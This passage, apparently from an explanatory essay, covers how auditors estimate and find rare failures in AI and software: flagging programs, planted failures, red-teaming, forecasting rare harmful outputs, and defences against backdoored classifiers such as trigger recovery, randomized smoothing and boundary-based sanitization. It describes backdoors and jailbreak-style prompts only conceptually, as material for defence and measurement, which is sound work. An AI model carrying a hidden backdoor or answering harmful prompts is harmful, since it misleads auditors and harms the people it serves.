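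If a program can read all 100 million answers, the auditor doesn't have to rely on a random sample to include the failures. Suppose the program flags 90% of the 100 catastrophic answers and 0.1% of the others. Reviewers who read all of the roughly 100,000 flagged answers will find 90 failures, while 3 million random checks would find about three. If they can't read them all, a random sample of about 3,300 flagged answers gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

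The reviewers also need to know how many failures the program misses, which they could try to estimate by sampling the unflagged answers. Only 10 of those 99.9 million answers are catastrophic, so finding one takes about 30 million checks. Even if the program missed half the failures, finding one would take about 6 million. A sample of a few thousand can therefore show that a program misses common errors, but not whether it catches 50% or 90% of these rare ones.

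An auditor can measure the program's catch rate by planting known failures. If the auditor plants 299 failures and the program flags them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of failures like those. But real failures may be harder to recognise than the ones an auditor thinks to plant.

Adding a second program helps if it catches what the first one misses. Two programs that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence. In experiments with separately written versions of the same software, the benefit was much smaller than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

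### Searching for failures

Testers can try to cause failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. In red-teaming, people or programs look for inputs that make a model misbehave. They may find failures that would almost never occur in a random sample, and one such input is enough to prove that the failure exists. But the results don't give an error rate for ordinary use, and an unsuccessful search shows only that these testers found nothing with the methods they used.

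Finding triggers can also help repair a model. Blocking individual triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can make new ones, so a defender needs to recover the rule behind them. Recovering the rule for a backdoor installed through training labels requires labelled examples. In one set of experiments by Kaneko, an existing trigger-search method labelled examples well enough to recover moderately complex rules, but more complex rules needed increasingly many extra examples. No efficient search can find a trigger for the signature-based backdoor.

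### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records whether a model gave a bad answer, but not how close it came to giving one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the probability p that each prompt produces a bad answer. They use the largest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with many more prompts:

1. Draw a random set of prompts and measure p for each.
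2. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt among 100 typically has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous among 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The straight line implies it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The highest p should therefore be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

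Small probabilities also add up over many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling would take a lot of computation, so in most experiments Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. This is much faster, but it doesn't count other wordings the model might use to express the same harmful information.

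The test used requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the trend among the ten highest scores continues beyond the tested range. A backdoor can break both assumptions, because an attacker chooses prompts that ordinary users would never write, and prompts without the trigger may give no sign that the model is close to failing.

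### Repairing a classifier without finding the trigger

Some defences try to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger. Self-correction does this when the right answers follow a simple rule. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each input, can disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the defender must know how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can use larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the classifier useless.

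*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that either repairs a classifier or rejects it. The method focuses on the classifier's boundary, where a small change to an input switches the answer. If many inputs lie close to the boundary, an attacker can easily change their answers. Testing for this directly is hard because tiny regions with the opposite answer can lie close to many inputs, and random queries will almost never land in them.

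A testable sanitization algorithm can query the classifier on any input and receives random inputs from the data. It either rejects the classifier or returns a new one that agrees with the original on most inputs and has few inputs near its boundary. It must not reject a classifier that already meets the promised conditions, such as having few inputs near its boundary.

According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026), the method works for any distribution of inputs, but the new classifier withstands only changes about √d times smaller than those the original was supposed to withstand, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, the changes must be about 100 times smaller. This loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. The new classifier may also have to disagree with the original on a noticeable share of inputs unless the boundary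 meets further conditions.

Lange and colleagues avoid the loss of distance when the inputs are Gaussian. A user can have the untrusted classifier label random inputs and train a replacement whose labels for most inputs stay the same when those inputs change slightly. If at most a fraction K·r of inputs lie within any distance r of a good classifier's boundary, the method takes about d^(K²/epsilon²) steps for small r, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With K = 1 and epsilon = 10%, that is d^100, so the method isn't yet practical.

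Both methods protect only against small changes to the input, so they don't cover a trigger that changes it substantially, such as a phrase added to a chatbot prompt.

### When rare errors are tolerable

Since testing can't establish extremely low failure rates, Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks whether critical software needs them. Many rare errors are acceptable because each one is cheap and reversible. If each of the chatbot's 100 worst answers led to a $10 refund, the refunds would total $1,000. Three million checks at ten cents each would cost $300,000 and find about three of those answers.

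Repairing each fault after its first failure can also limit the harm. Suppose engineers always make the repair before the fault can cause a second failure, and other safeguards prevent an accident in 99 of 100 failures. Each fault then causes at most 0.01 accidents on average, however often it would have caused failures if left unrepaired. Ten such faults cause at most 0.1 accidents on average.

This argument doesn't hold if even one accident is intolerable. It also depends on someone noticing the first failure. An applicant who uses the bank's backdoor has no reason to report it, and the approved loan may look like any other.

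A single fault can also cause many failures before engineers respond. For example, a harmful prompt might spread online, and 50,000 people might use it successfully before the company blocks it. The repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure.
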